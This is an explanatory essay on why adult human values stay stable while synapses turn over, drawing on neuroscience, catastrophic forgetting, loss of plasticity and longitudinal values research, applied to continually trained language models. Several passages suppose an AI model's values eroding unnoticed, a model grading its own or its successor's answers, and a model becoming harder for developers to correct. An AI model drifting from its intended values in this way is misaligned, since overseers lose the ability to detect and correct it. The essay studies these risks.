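# Why adult human values stay stable while the brain keeps changing, and what that implies for continually trained AI

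## What stays stable and what keeps changing

Human values are lasting priorities, such as honesty, security or loyalty, that guide a person's choices across many kinds of situation. In adults they change slowly, so someone who puts honesty first at thirty will probably still do so at fifty. But the connections between nerve cells in the brain grow, shrink, appear and disappear throughout adult life, in some regions within weeks. Neuroscientists don't yet know how values last for decades in a brain that changes this much. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually get stability in the opposite way, by fixing the network's internal connections before release. Researchers are now building models whose connections keep changing during use, and nobody yet knows whether such a model would keep its values as steadily as an adult does.

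### Values, and two measures of their stability

A value is broader than an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of one thing. One value can underlie many attitudes, and an attitude can change while the value stays the same. For example, someone who values security may favour nuclear power because it makes the energy supply safer, then oppose it after an accident while still valuing security just as much.

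Psychologists use personality traits to describe people without going through their whole past. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes traits as fairly stable differences between individuals that hold over time and across tasks. A trait such as shyness is about how someone tends to behave, whereas a value is about what that person holds important, so a shy person can prize friendship above almost everything. A habit is a behaviour that a familiar cue sets off with little thought, like locking the door on the way out, and it can continue for years after the person has stopped worrying about burglars.

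The border between values and habits is not sharp. Someone who values honesty will usually also have the habit of telling the truth, and an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot always tell which produced it. So a change in behaviour, in a person or a retrained AI system, is not enough on its own to show that a value has changed.

Researchers who follow people's values over time use two measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions about whether those values are stable. Suppose five people rate how much security matters to them, on a scale from 1 to 7, at age thirty and at forty. The table shows two possible outcomes.

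| Person | Age 30 | Age 40, if everyone rises | Age 40, if two people trade places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| David | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Eva | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with age 30 | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If everyone's score rises, the average goes from 4 to 5, which is called mean-level change. But everyone keeps the same position, from Ana with the lowest score to Eva with the highest, so rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their position relative to one another, is perfect. Researchers express it as a correlation, which runs from −1 (a complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). If Ana and Carla trade places instead, the average stays the same and the correlation drops to 0.6. Researchers who follow adult values over time therefore need both measures, because the average alone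 wouldn't show that Ana and Carla had traded places, and the correlation alone wouldn't show that the whole group had grown more cautious.

Some of the gap between a measured correlation and 1 is noise, because people answer the same questionnaire a little differently from one week to the next. A correlation across thousands of people can also be high even if a few of them have changed completely.

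### Connections that come and go

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The sending cell releases a chemical, and receptors on the receiving cell detect it. Most synapses that excite the receiving cell sit on a dendritic spine, a small protrusion from one of the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron takes in signals. Jones (2006), in *Kinetics of Synaptic Protein Turnover Regulate Synaptic Size*, compares a spine to a tiny mushroom. Larger spines carry stronger synapses (Berry and Nedivi, 2017, *Spine dynamics*), so an image of a spine roughly indicates whether a connection exists and how strong it is. Synaptic plasticity is change in either the existence or the strength of connections, and most neuroscientists consider it the physical basis of learning.

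To measure how long spines last, researchers have to find the same ones repeatedly in a living animal. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, did this in the mouse hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that mammals need for remembering events. They used mice in which scattered neurons produce a green fluorescent protein, implanted a sealed glass tube just above the hippocampus, and imaged the glowing dendrites through a miniature lens system inside the tube. Every three days they imaged the same stretches of dendrite and recorded whether each spine was present, gone or new. Over 21 days, 46% of the spines appeared in every session.

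That raw figure makes the hippocampus look more stable than it is. Spines there stand so close together that two can blur into one, and a blurred pair disappears from the image only when both are gone. When the team checked dendrites in tissue slices with a microscope almost nine times sharper, 23% of the apparently single spines turned out to be two spines and another 6% turned out to be three. They corrected for this with a model in which a fraction $f$ of spines is permanent and the rest have a mean lifetime of $\tau$ days. Leaving aside spines that vanish and regrow in the same spot, the share of the original spines still present after $t$ days is then

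$$S(t) = f + (1 - f)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The model that best fit the hippocampal data had no permanent spines and a mean spine lifetime of about 10 days, so 37% of the original spines would remain after 10 days and 5% after a month. Allowing for uncertainty, Attardo and colleagues give a mean lifetime of one to two weeks, which implies nearly complete replacement in three to six weeks. Some models with a permanent minority also fit the data acceptably, so a few spines could be permanent. Other researchers had disputed the rates, but *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* (2018), which used a sharper microscope in live mice, also reported high turnover, though from only three animals over four days.

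The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is much steadier. Attardo and colleagues applied their analysis to earlier data from mouse cortex. The best-fitting model had 50 to 60% permanent spines, with the rest lasting about 5 days. By the same formula, more than half of the original spines would remain after a month, and the share would hardly fall after that. Berry and Nedivi put the persistent share somewhat higher, at about 70% in adult mice, up from 35% at three weeks of age. Younger animals also lose spines overall. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, a 2020 review, reports that juvenile mice lose 13 to 20% of their cortical spines in two weeks and gain only 5 to 8%. So the cortex becomes more stable with age, though a large minority of its spines still come and go in adulthood. The long-lived spines are an obvious place to look for whatever keeps an adult's values steady.

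Learning does not explain all of this change. Attardo and colleagues moved some of their mice into an enriched environment halfway through the experiment and found no significant difference in how fast hippocampal spines turned over. *Synaptic turnover is both stable and dynamic*, a summary of experiments by Eggl, Chater, Petkovic and colleagues (2023), describes spines that grew and shrank considerably over about an hour without stimulation. Big spines tended to shrink and small ones to grow, while the population as a whole kept the same properties.

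### What the turnover figures leave open

Some spines that appear in images are not working synapses. Berry and Nedivi discuss studies that tracked spines together with PSD-95, a protein that anchors receptors and helps a synapse to last. About 20% of spines lacked it. These were short-lived and accounted for most of the turnover, and Berry and Nedivi think they are mostly brief trial contacts with little effect on the long-term wiring. This seriously qualifies the evidence of turnover in the cortex, because many of the spines that come and go there may never have been functioning connections. It explains less of the turnover in the hippocampus. If nearly every spine there disappears within weeks, spines without PSD-95 can't account for all of the loss unless they make up far more than a fifth of the spines in that region.

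Counting surviving spines also understates plasticity, because a spine that stays in place can still change size, and the strength of its connection changes with it.

These figures come from animals because the method requires surgery and genetically labelled neurons. Human spines may well turn over more slowly, since the mouse hippocampus holds a memory for roughly three to four weeks and the human hippocampus holds it for longer. The evidence does extend to primates: *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex* (2022) followed spines in four monkeys over two weeks and recorded both new and lost ones in the prefrontal cortex, which in humans is important for planning and judgement.

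The largest gap in this evidence is the link between spines and values. Nobody has found the synapses that hold a value, and questionnaires can't be used to measure values in mice. Hippocampal turnover bears most directly on memory for events. Attardo and colleagues suggest that spines there last about as long as the hippocampus needs to keep a memory. They note that the groups of hippocampal neurons that encode an animal's location also change over about a month, an example of what neuroscientists call representational drift. The imaging shows that some circuits in an adult brain are remade many times over and others are remade in part, but it is unknown whether these include the circuits behind a person's honesty.

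### Weights, training and release

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly activity in one unit affects the next, roughly equivalent to the strength of a synapse. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how training sets the weights. They start out random. A program then repeatedly runs examples through the network, compares each output with the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. For a language model, most of the examples are text, and the task is to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves as they intend.

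After that, developers release the model and its weights stay fixed. Every user of that version gets the same weights, and praising the model doesn't change them. This is its clearest difference from a brain. *Synaptic turnover is both stable and dynamic* adds that even minor adjustments to an artificial network's connections can give vastly different results. That is too strong as a general rule, since developers routinely round a model's weights to save memory and lose little performance. But an artificial network doesn't need to withstand constant turnover, because its connections don't change in ordinary use.

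A language model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, however. The model responds to everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the model's response to an input $x$ as a draw from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$, where $z$ is the system's internal state, made up of its weights, its context and any stored memories. If anything in $z$ changes, the same question can get a different answer. They distinguish three levels of continual learning, according to which part of the state changes.

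In-context learning happens within a session. Information builds up over the conversation, affects later replies, and is lost when the session ends. In storage-based learning, the system writes information to an outside store, such as a file or a database, and reads it back in later sessions. Neither kind of learning changes the weights. Parameter-based learning does change them, in response to what the system encounters after release, and the changes carry over to every later session. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off changes, such as a customer fine-tuning a model (giving it a short course of extra training) or a company releasing a new version, because the system is not adapting on its own.

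They call a system "frozen" only if it does none of these things, which is stricter than the usual meaning. Frozen-weight deployment usually means releasing a model whose weights do not change in use, but the model can still draw on context and notes. When a chatbot today seems to be getting to know someone, it is usually doing so through context and notes, with its weights unchanged.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing a system at different times using a behavioural profile, which covers what the system can do and what it tends to do, including how honest it is and what kinds of request it refuses. These tendencies are closer to traits than to values, but they are what testers can observe. Testers can easily measure mean-level change in a single model by scoring it before and after an update. Measuring rank-order stability requires a group, such as many copies of a model that have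 each learned from a different user.

In late 2026, every mainstream chatbot uses in-context learning, and nearly all keep stored notes. In June, OpenAI introduced a memory system for ChatGPT that revises what it has stored about a user over time. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported that paying subscribers in the United States would get it first and free users some weeks later.

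Updating a model's weights after deployment is still mostly at the research stage. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as largely static and proposed a separate "sleep" phase for working new knowledge into them. A month later, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thought a paper on a self-modifying model might come to be seen as a turning point, because models are normally trained and then frozen. To test the self-modifying model, the researchers gave it a broken version of itself to repair.

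At least one commercial model is an exception. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding model Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current model, turns users' reactions into reward signals, and uses these to adjust all the weights. It then tests the updated model and releases it if performance has not slipped. Because the company tests and releases each update, Composer is a borderline case of what Pacchiardi and colleagues call parameter-based learning. It is clearly continual training, though, which is the repeated updating of a model's weights after its first release, often on data from use.

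## Why learning a new skill can overwrite an old value

When Cursor retrains Composer on live use, each update adjusts all the weights, including those that store what the model learned earlier. Brains face a similar problem because they have to store new memories in circuits that already hold old ones. A system has to change enough to learn, but not so easily that it loses what it knew. Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, named this the stability–plasticity dilemma.

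### Knowing when to change

Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asks how a system can adapt quickly to changes in its surroundings that affect its "behavioral success" while resisting those that don't. For example, the way adults reach for objects they see is stable, but they can adapt rapidly when an experimenter makes them look through inverting prisms. The circuits involved were evidently able to change all along, so something must have kept them from changing in response to every other signal. In Grossberg's view, individual cells can't tell which changes matter, because each cell has access only to its own signals, and those don't show whether the whole system is succeeding or failing.

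Memory also runs out of room. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, illustrate this with the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other. It can store about 0.138 random patterns per neuron, so 1,000 neurons hold about 138 patterns. Beyond that limit the network can't recall any of them, old or new. One remedy is to let old patterns fade steadily, which means that some forgetting is the price of continuing to learn. (Some writers call this collapse "catastrophic forgetting", but the term more often means a severe loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new.)

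### The network that lost its sums

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 by training a standard neural network on simple addition (described in French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). They first trained it on the 17 "ones" sums, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" sums, such as 2 + 5 and 7 + 2. Within five rounds, its accuracy on the ones sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero.

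People usually forget less abruptly. In an experiment that French describes, Barnes and Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The participants forgot the first pairs fairly gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to this one, it again forgot abruptly.

Living brains sometimes show catastrophic interference too, though. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that it affects people learning movements under some conditions, while under others they seem immune to it. French also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They made the second switch no faster than the first, as if nothing remained of the original training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could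 later switch between them quickly.

French traces the problem to networks using the same weights for everything they learn, which also lets them generalise to new examples. Designs that keep memories more separate forget less but tend to generalise less well. French also reports that interference disappeared in networks first trained on a broad sample from a regular, well-structured domain. Today's language models get very broad training before learning a specific skill, so McCloskey and Cohen's figures are a poor guide to how fast such a model would forget.

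### A worked example with two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show how overwriting happens. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output is

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose the network has one "value", which is to give an output of 1 when the input is (1, 1). The weights (0.5, 0.5) achieve this, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Now a developer wants to add a "skill", which is to give an output of 1 when the input is (1, 0). The present output for that input is only 0.5, so the developer trains the network on the skill alone. Each round of training changes each weight according to

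$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

where $t$ is the target and $\eta$ is the step size, here 0.5. A weight therefore changes in proportion to the error and to its own input. The second input is 0 in the skill, so $w_2$ never moves, and $w_1$ has to make up the whole difference.

| Rounds of skill training | Weights | Skill output (target 1) | Value output (target 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
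| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | (0.875, 0.5) | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| Many | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |

The network learns the skill, but its output for the value is now 1.5. The weights (1, 0) would have met both targets, but training on the skill doesn't lower $w_2$ to 0, because $w_2$ has no effect on the output for the input (1, 0). Training instead makes the smallest change to the weights that meets the skill target, moving them 0.5 from the starting point to (1, 0.5), while (1, 0) is about 0.71 away. So even a small change to the weights can damage old learning. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a blog post on the field, similarly explains that training on a new task changes the weights to reduce the new error, with no pressure to keep the old error low. Developers can add that pressure by mixing old examples into the new training (replay) or by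 penalising changes to important weights.

The damage also depends on how much the two inputs overlap. If the value had used the input (0, 1) with a target of 0.5, the skill training would not have changed it, because the two inputs would not have overlapped. In this network, the change to an old output after one round is the step size, times the error on the new example, times the overlap between the two inputs (here 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1). In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive a more elaborate version of this product for language models. They use it to distinguish sudden forgetting, caused by a few strongly conflicting updates, from slow erosion, caused by many weak conflicts adding up.

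### Why a value might be harder to keep than a skill

The arithmetic above would be the same if the labels "value" and "skill" were swapped, except that the skill would be lost. The argument that values are harder to keep depends on what happens after the loss, particularly whether anyone notices and corrects it.

The loss of a value can be harder to notice than the loss of a skill, especially if it happens slowly. Someone who has forgotten their Spanish will find out when they try to order dinner in Madrid, and can then take lessons. But a person who has come to care less about honesty may never get a signal like that, because small lies often make life easier. In Grossberg's terms, the system should change when its behavioural success is at stake, but a weakened value can leave success at most tasks unchanged or even improve it. This stretches the argument beyond Grossberg's own examples,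 which concern perception.

Changing a learner's values can also change the standard by which it judges itself. People judge their own conduct partly by their values, so a person who comes to care less about honesty will also be less troubled by a lie, and may see nothing wrong when looking back over the past year. Forgetting Spanish, by contrast, doesn't change what counts as good Spanish. In the two-weight network, which is a crude model of this problem, an observer who has kept the original target of 1 can compare it with the output of 1.5 and find an error of 0.5. If the learner's only record of the target is its own present output, it compares 1.5 with 1.5 and the error is zero.

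Overwriting in neural networks is well established. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it, French reports that Ratcliff found the same in networks of several types and sizes, and the arithmetic shows why it happens. In this kind of training, errors on examples that aren't in the data also don't change the weights. The rest of the argument is conjecture. Nobody knows whether human values share circuits with skills closely enough for one to overwrite the other, and we can't tell from Grossberg's theory of perception or McCloskey and Cohen's sums how often people fail to notice that their values have changed.

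Values may not be worse off than skills. People can also lose a skill they rarely need, such as first aid, without noticing. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* makes the same point about AI models, where a little extra training can damage abilities that the user never thought to test. Values guide choices in many situations, so ordinary life may give them more practice than most skills get. A person's standards also don't have to change together. Someone who has grown careless about honesty may still value friendship and notice that friends have stopped trusting them.

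The concern about shifting standards applies less to most AI training than to people, because a program outside the model usually calculates the error, using targets that stay the same as the model changes. The concern becomes serious when a model grades its own answers or its successor's, because a changed value can then affect the grading. Developers can also keep an old copy of the model and compare it with the new one, but they would catch a changed value only if they thought to test for it. The risk that a change goes unnoticed therefore seems to apply to AI more than the risk that the learner's own standard shifts.

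### When a network stops learning

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming unable to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested for it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired 1,000 classes of object to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then sorted 200 new ones. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well.

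On early tasks the networks got up to 88% of the new pictures right. By the 2,000th task they did no better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and sometimes worse. The group's earlier *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reported a fall from 89% to 77%. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise 100 classes of picture, adding five at a time, and compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but hurt accuracy after 40 classes, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch.

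The most severe case was a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. The experimenters changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and a standard learning method did worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, the method's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed on every attempt. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, contributing almost nothing to its output.

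Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives the least-used units a fresh random start. It does this rarely (about once every 200 updates in one layer of 512 units), and each renewed unit begins with no influence on the output, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the 100-class experiment, this eliminated the loss of plasticity. The method loosely resembles the turnover of cortical spines, many of which seem to be brief trial contacts, although Dohare and colleagues compare it to trial and error in evolution and behaviour. A later paper, *NeuMoSync* (2026), reports that continual backpropagation prevented decline on its tests, which include memorising random associations, but that the network's learning stayed low throughout.

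These networks were small by today's standards, and the tasks were artificial. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they took a copy of the model, measured how efficiently it learned Vietnamese, and discarded the copy. Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, though the effect was fairly small and began later in larger models. The number of language blocks before the decline began, $T$, depended on the number of weights, $P$, roughly as

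$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Under this formula, doubling a model's size postpones the decline by about 77%, so size helps but with diminishing returns. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This prediction is extrapolated from much smaller models, but it fits reasonably well with later evidence. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after further training to follow instructions, a billion-weight model initially trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several tests than a version initially trained on 2.3 trillion. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

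Springer and colleagues' explanation suggests that a network can become harder to teach and more prone to forgetting at the same time. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models, those with longer initial training lost more of what they had learned. Further training had a similar effect. A heavily trained network can therefore adapt badly because each change to its weights does more damage to its earlier learning, so becoming harder to teach doesn't guarantee that it will keep its values.

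Researchers have not agreed on why models lose the ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured dormant units, growing weights and several other possible causes, and none of them tracked the decline in every model. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, propose that by the time a new task begins, most small changes to the weights no longer make a useful difference to the error, so training has no direction to follow. Ren and colleagues point instead to the final layer of a language model, which converts its internal activity into predictions and passes the error signal back during training. Restoring that layer recovered part of the lost ability to learn.

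*Local Redundancy* (2026) warns that losing plasticity early in training compromises later stages, including alignment, when developers train a model to behave as they intend. A model that had lost plasticity by then might take on its intended values only weakly, and its developers would have more trouble correcting any values they had got wrong.

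## Whether adult values settle in youth or stay open

If people lost plasticity as some of Dohare and colleagues' networks did, adult values might last simply because adults could no longer change them. A similar, long-standing view in psychology is that people form their values in youth and the values then settle. A rival view is that people can change their values at any age but usually do so slowly. Under either view, a person's values would look much the same from one year to the next, so researchers can tell which is right only by following the same people for a long time.

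### What long-term studies have found

Most of these studies draw on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which places ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The ten fall into four groups. Conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) sit opposite openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism). The self-transcendence values, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (care for everyone and for nature), sit opposite the self-enhancement values, achievement and power.

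Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 across the ten values over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so these young adults' values were fairly stable and became more stable with age. The study also compared each person's earlier and later rankings of the ten values. For three quarters of the group, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four.

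In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders across a wider range of ages, 25 to 75, for three years and also found their value priorities highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards.

A German study only partly fits the idea that values settle after youth, which predicts that their stability should rise and then stay high. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues analysed the answers of 242 peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when they were 28 on average, to 2017, when they were 46. The participants rated their values about every three and a half years, and the correlations from one round to the next ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Openness to change became more stable, with the correlation rising from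 0.55 across the first gap to 0.67 across the last. Conservation became less stable, falling from 0.69 to 0.54, while self-transcendence reached 0.69 in the participants' early thirties before dropping to 0.48 in their forties. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the sample was small and each group of values was measured with only two or three questions. But the results don't support the idea that all of a person's values settle at the same age.

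Average scores also changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. Smallenbroek and colleagues also used 26 years of data on values from 19,566 people in a survey representative of the German population. The table shows how the averages changed in each group of participants.

| Participants | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
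| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young adults (Vecchione and colleagues) | Rose | Rose | Power rose, achievement fell | Steady |
| Dutch adults (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) | Conformity steady | Universalism rose, benevolence steady | Achievement fell | Stimulation fell, hedonism rose, self-direction steady |
| German activists (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | Rose | Rose | Fell | Fell, then recovered |
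| German population (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | Rose | Rose | Fell | Fell |

In three of the four groups, people came to care more about order, tradition and other people as they aged, but the shifts were modest. Universalism, which moved fastest among the Dutch, gained about 0.02 standard deviations a year. After ten years at that rate, someone who started in the middle of the group would score higher than about 58% of the group did at the start.

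In New Zealand, by contrast, people's ratings fell in all four groups of values within three years, according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's summary, although conflicting values should tend to move in opposite directions. Some of the fall may be a change in how generously people used the rating scale. The Dutch study guarded against this by subtracting each person's average rating from all their scores, so the results show only how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values.

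### How noise and short studies distort the figures

Noisy answers make values look less stable than they are. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier research in which people who repeated a values questionnaire after six weeks gave answers that correlated at 0.75 on average, against 0.56 after one to two years. Few people change their values in six weeks, so most of the gap between 0.75 and 1 is probably noise. If the answers are equally noisy on both occasions, then

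$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \text{reliability}$$

where reliability is the correlation between two sets of answers when nothing real has changed. Taking 0.75 as the reliability, the true correlation over one to two years is 0.56 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.75.

This correction works only if the reliability figure comes from a comparable study. Dividing Vecchione and colleagues' 0.77 by 0.75 would give an impossible correlation of 1.03, so their participants presumably answered more consistently than those in the six-week study.

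Noise can also look like change within individuals. About half of the variation in Smallenbroek and Stanciu's data was within people, which they present as a sign that values develop in adulthood. But individual differences in the rate of steady change accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation, and age, gender, generation, time and the state of the economy together explained at most another 6%. Most of the within-person variation must therefore be short-term fluctuation, error, or change too irregular for the model to capture.

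Short studies have the opposite effect, because slow change has little time to build up. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) followed personality traits across 50 years and found an average rank-order stability of 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. If the traits had changed at a steady rate, the corrected figure would imply a correlation of 0.977 over one year and 0.93 over three. Researchers who stopped after three years could easily have concluded that traits barely change.

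The steady rate is a simplification, since people probably change faster in their teens than later. Values may also be more stable than traits, as *Stability and change in values* (Jin, 2010) found by combining the results of earlier long-term studies. But a three-year study like the one in New Zealand can't show how well someone's values at 25 predict their values at 75.

### The case that values settle in youth

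The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values in their early years and mostly keep them. On this account, a society's values change mainly because older generations die and younger ones with different values replace them.

Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested two hypotheses about how openness to attitude change varies with age. The impressionable-years hypothesis is that people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so afterward. The increasing-persistence hypothesis is that resistance to change builds up gradually throughout life. They used American election surveys from 1956 to 1980 that reinterviewed the same people, and fitted models that estimate real change and random error separately. The results supported the first hypothesis and went against the second. People aged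 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers than younger adults, but in the models this came from more random error, with no increase in real change.

Young adults might change more only because more happens to them. They leave home, start work and face many political questions for the first time, and a 60-year-old in the same situation might change just as much. *Opening "Openness to Change"*, an article in Political Research Quarterly, tests this with the Watergate scandal, which led to President Nixon's resignation in 1974. Researchers could hold exposure constant and check whether young people still reacted more strongly, and the results supported the impressionable-years hypothesis. This strengthens the case considerably, because noise and exposure are the two most obvious alternative explanations for the difference between young and old.

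Research on values shows the same pattern. Jin found that rank-order stability rises with age and peaks towards the end of emerging adulthood, the period between adolescence and full adulthood. Both the Dutch and the German studies found that values changed faster in younger adults.

The main weakness of the case is that its best evidence is about political attitudes, which can change while the values behind them stay the same. If values are harder to change than attitudes, they could settle earlier than these studies suggest, or keep shifting too slowly for an election survey to detect.

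### The case that values stay open

In the Dutch study, Smallenbroek and Stanciu found people's values changing at every age they studied, which counts against a strict version of the settling view. Benevolence and conformity, for example, became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones. They favour a theory in which a person's surroundings can modify values at any age, and new roles, such as becoming a parent, drive much of the change. In Germany, Smallenbroek and colleagues found all four groups of values changing up to age 40. These findings are evidence against the claim that values stop changing at about 25, but much weaker evidence against the claim that people change most in youth.

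If adult values stay open to change, major upheavals ought to change them. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies of events such as war, emigration, the birth of a child and economic crisis. The average change was about a third of a standard deviation. The biggest effects were on conservation values, which changed by 0.94 standard deviations after war or terrorist attacks and by 0.79 after economic upheaval, but these figures are based on three and two samples, respectively.

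The same analysis gives reasons to be cautious about attributing the changes to the events. Pop and David also measured change over time in samples that had experienced no particular event. Values in these samples changed by 0.28 to 0.46 standard deviations, about as much as for all events combined, so some of the change after an event would probably have happened anyway. Results also varied so much between studies that Pop and David consider a single overall effect unreliable. Their averages are positive for all four groups of values, even the conflicting ones, so they probably show how much people changed but not in which direction. Some participants were children, adolescents or students, whose values both sides expect to change.

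There is better evidence on personality traits. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2024) analysed seven large surveys with 196,256 participants and found several consistent changes in traits in response to life events. *How people interpret life milestones is tied to how their personalities develop* (Setionago, 2026) describes newer research in which the results depended on a person's age and gender, how they saw the event, and who rated their personality. The same divorce might therefore change two people in different ways, and an average over both could be near zero.

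People may even become more open to change again in old age. In *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009) describe studies in which young adults were fairly easy to persuade, middle-aged adults resisted most, and older adults were easier to persuade again. They think social power is part of the reason, because people expect those in charge to stand firm, and Americans are most likely to be in charge in midlife. Among 912 working adults, power over others at work, such as supervising staff or recommending promotions, rose until midlife and then declined. Prompting people to think about power also made them value firmness more. In a large national sample, holding powerful roles partly accounted for the link between age and resistance to persuasion.

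This seems to contradict Krosnick and Alwin, who attributed the inconsistent answers of people over 65 to noise. (Krosnick is an author of both papers.) But Krosnick and Alwin estimated how much people's attitudes had changed over several years, while research on persuasion measures how readily people would change them. An 80-year-old who is easy to persuade may still change little if people rarely try to persuade them. If Eaton and colleagues are right, some of middle-aged people's resistance to change comes from their position in society and might fade when they lose that position. That would make it unlike the loss of plasticity in a neural network, which persists until someone intervenes.

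### Telling a lasting change from a passing one

A correlation between two surveys can't show whether people who changed their answers will go back to their old ones. Suppose the correlation over four years is 0.77, ignoring noise. If people vary around a fixed baseline, the correlation after 40 years will still be about 0.77, because the changes don't accumulate. If every change lasts and the next one builds on it, the correlation will fall to 0.77^10, or about 0.07. Researchers need at least three surveys of the same people to tell these possibilities apart.

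Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a test on this idea. "Personal culture" is the sociologists' term for a person's attitudes, beliefs, values and practices. They compare two models of how someone answers the same question at different times:

$$\text{Active updating:}\quad y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

$$\text{Settled dispositions:}\quad y_t = U + v_t$$

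Here $y_t$ is the person's answer at time $t$, and $v_t$ stands for whatever influences it at the time, such as a recent conversation or a misread question. In the active-updating model, each influence changes the starting point for the next answer. In the settled-dispositions model, the person has a fixed baseline $U$, and each influence wears off. If the settled-dispositions model is right, something in the brain has to hold $U$ steady while the person's answers vary.

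To find out which model fits better, Kiley and Vaisey predict the third answer from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta y_1$$

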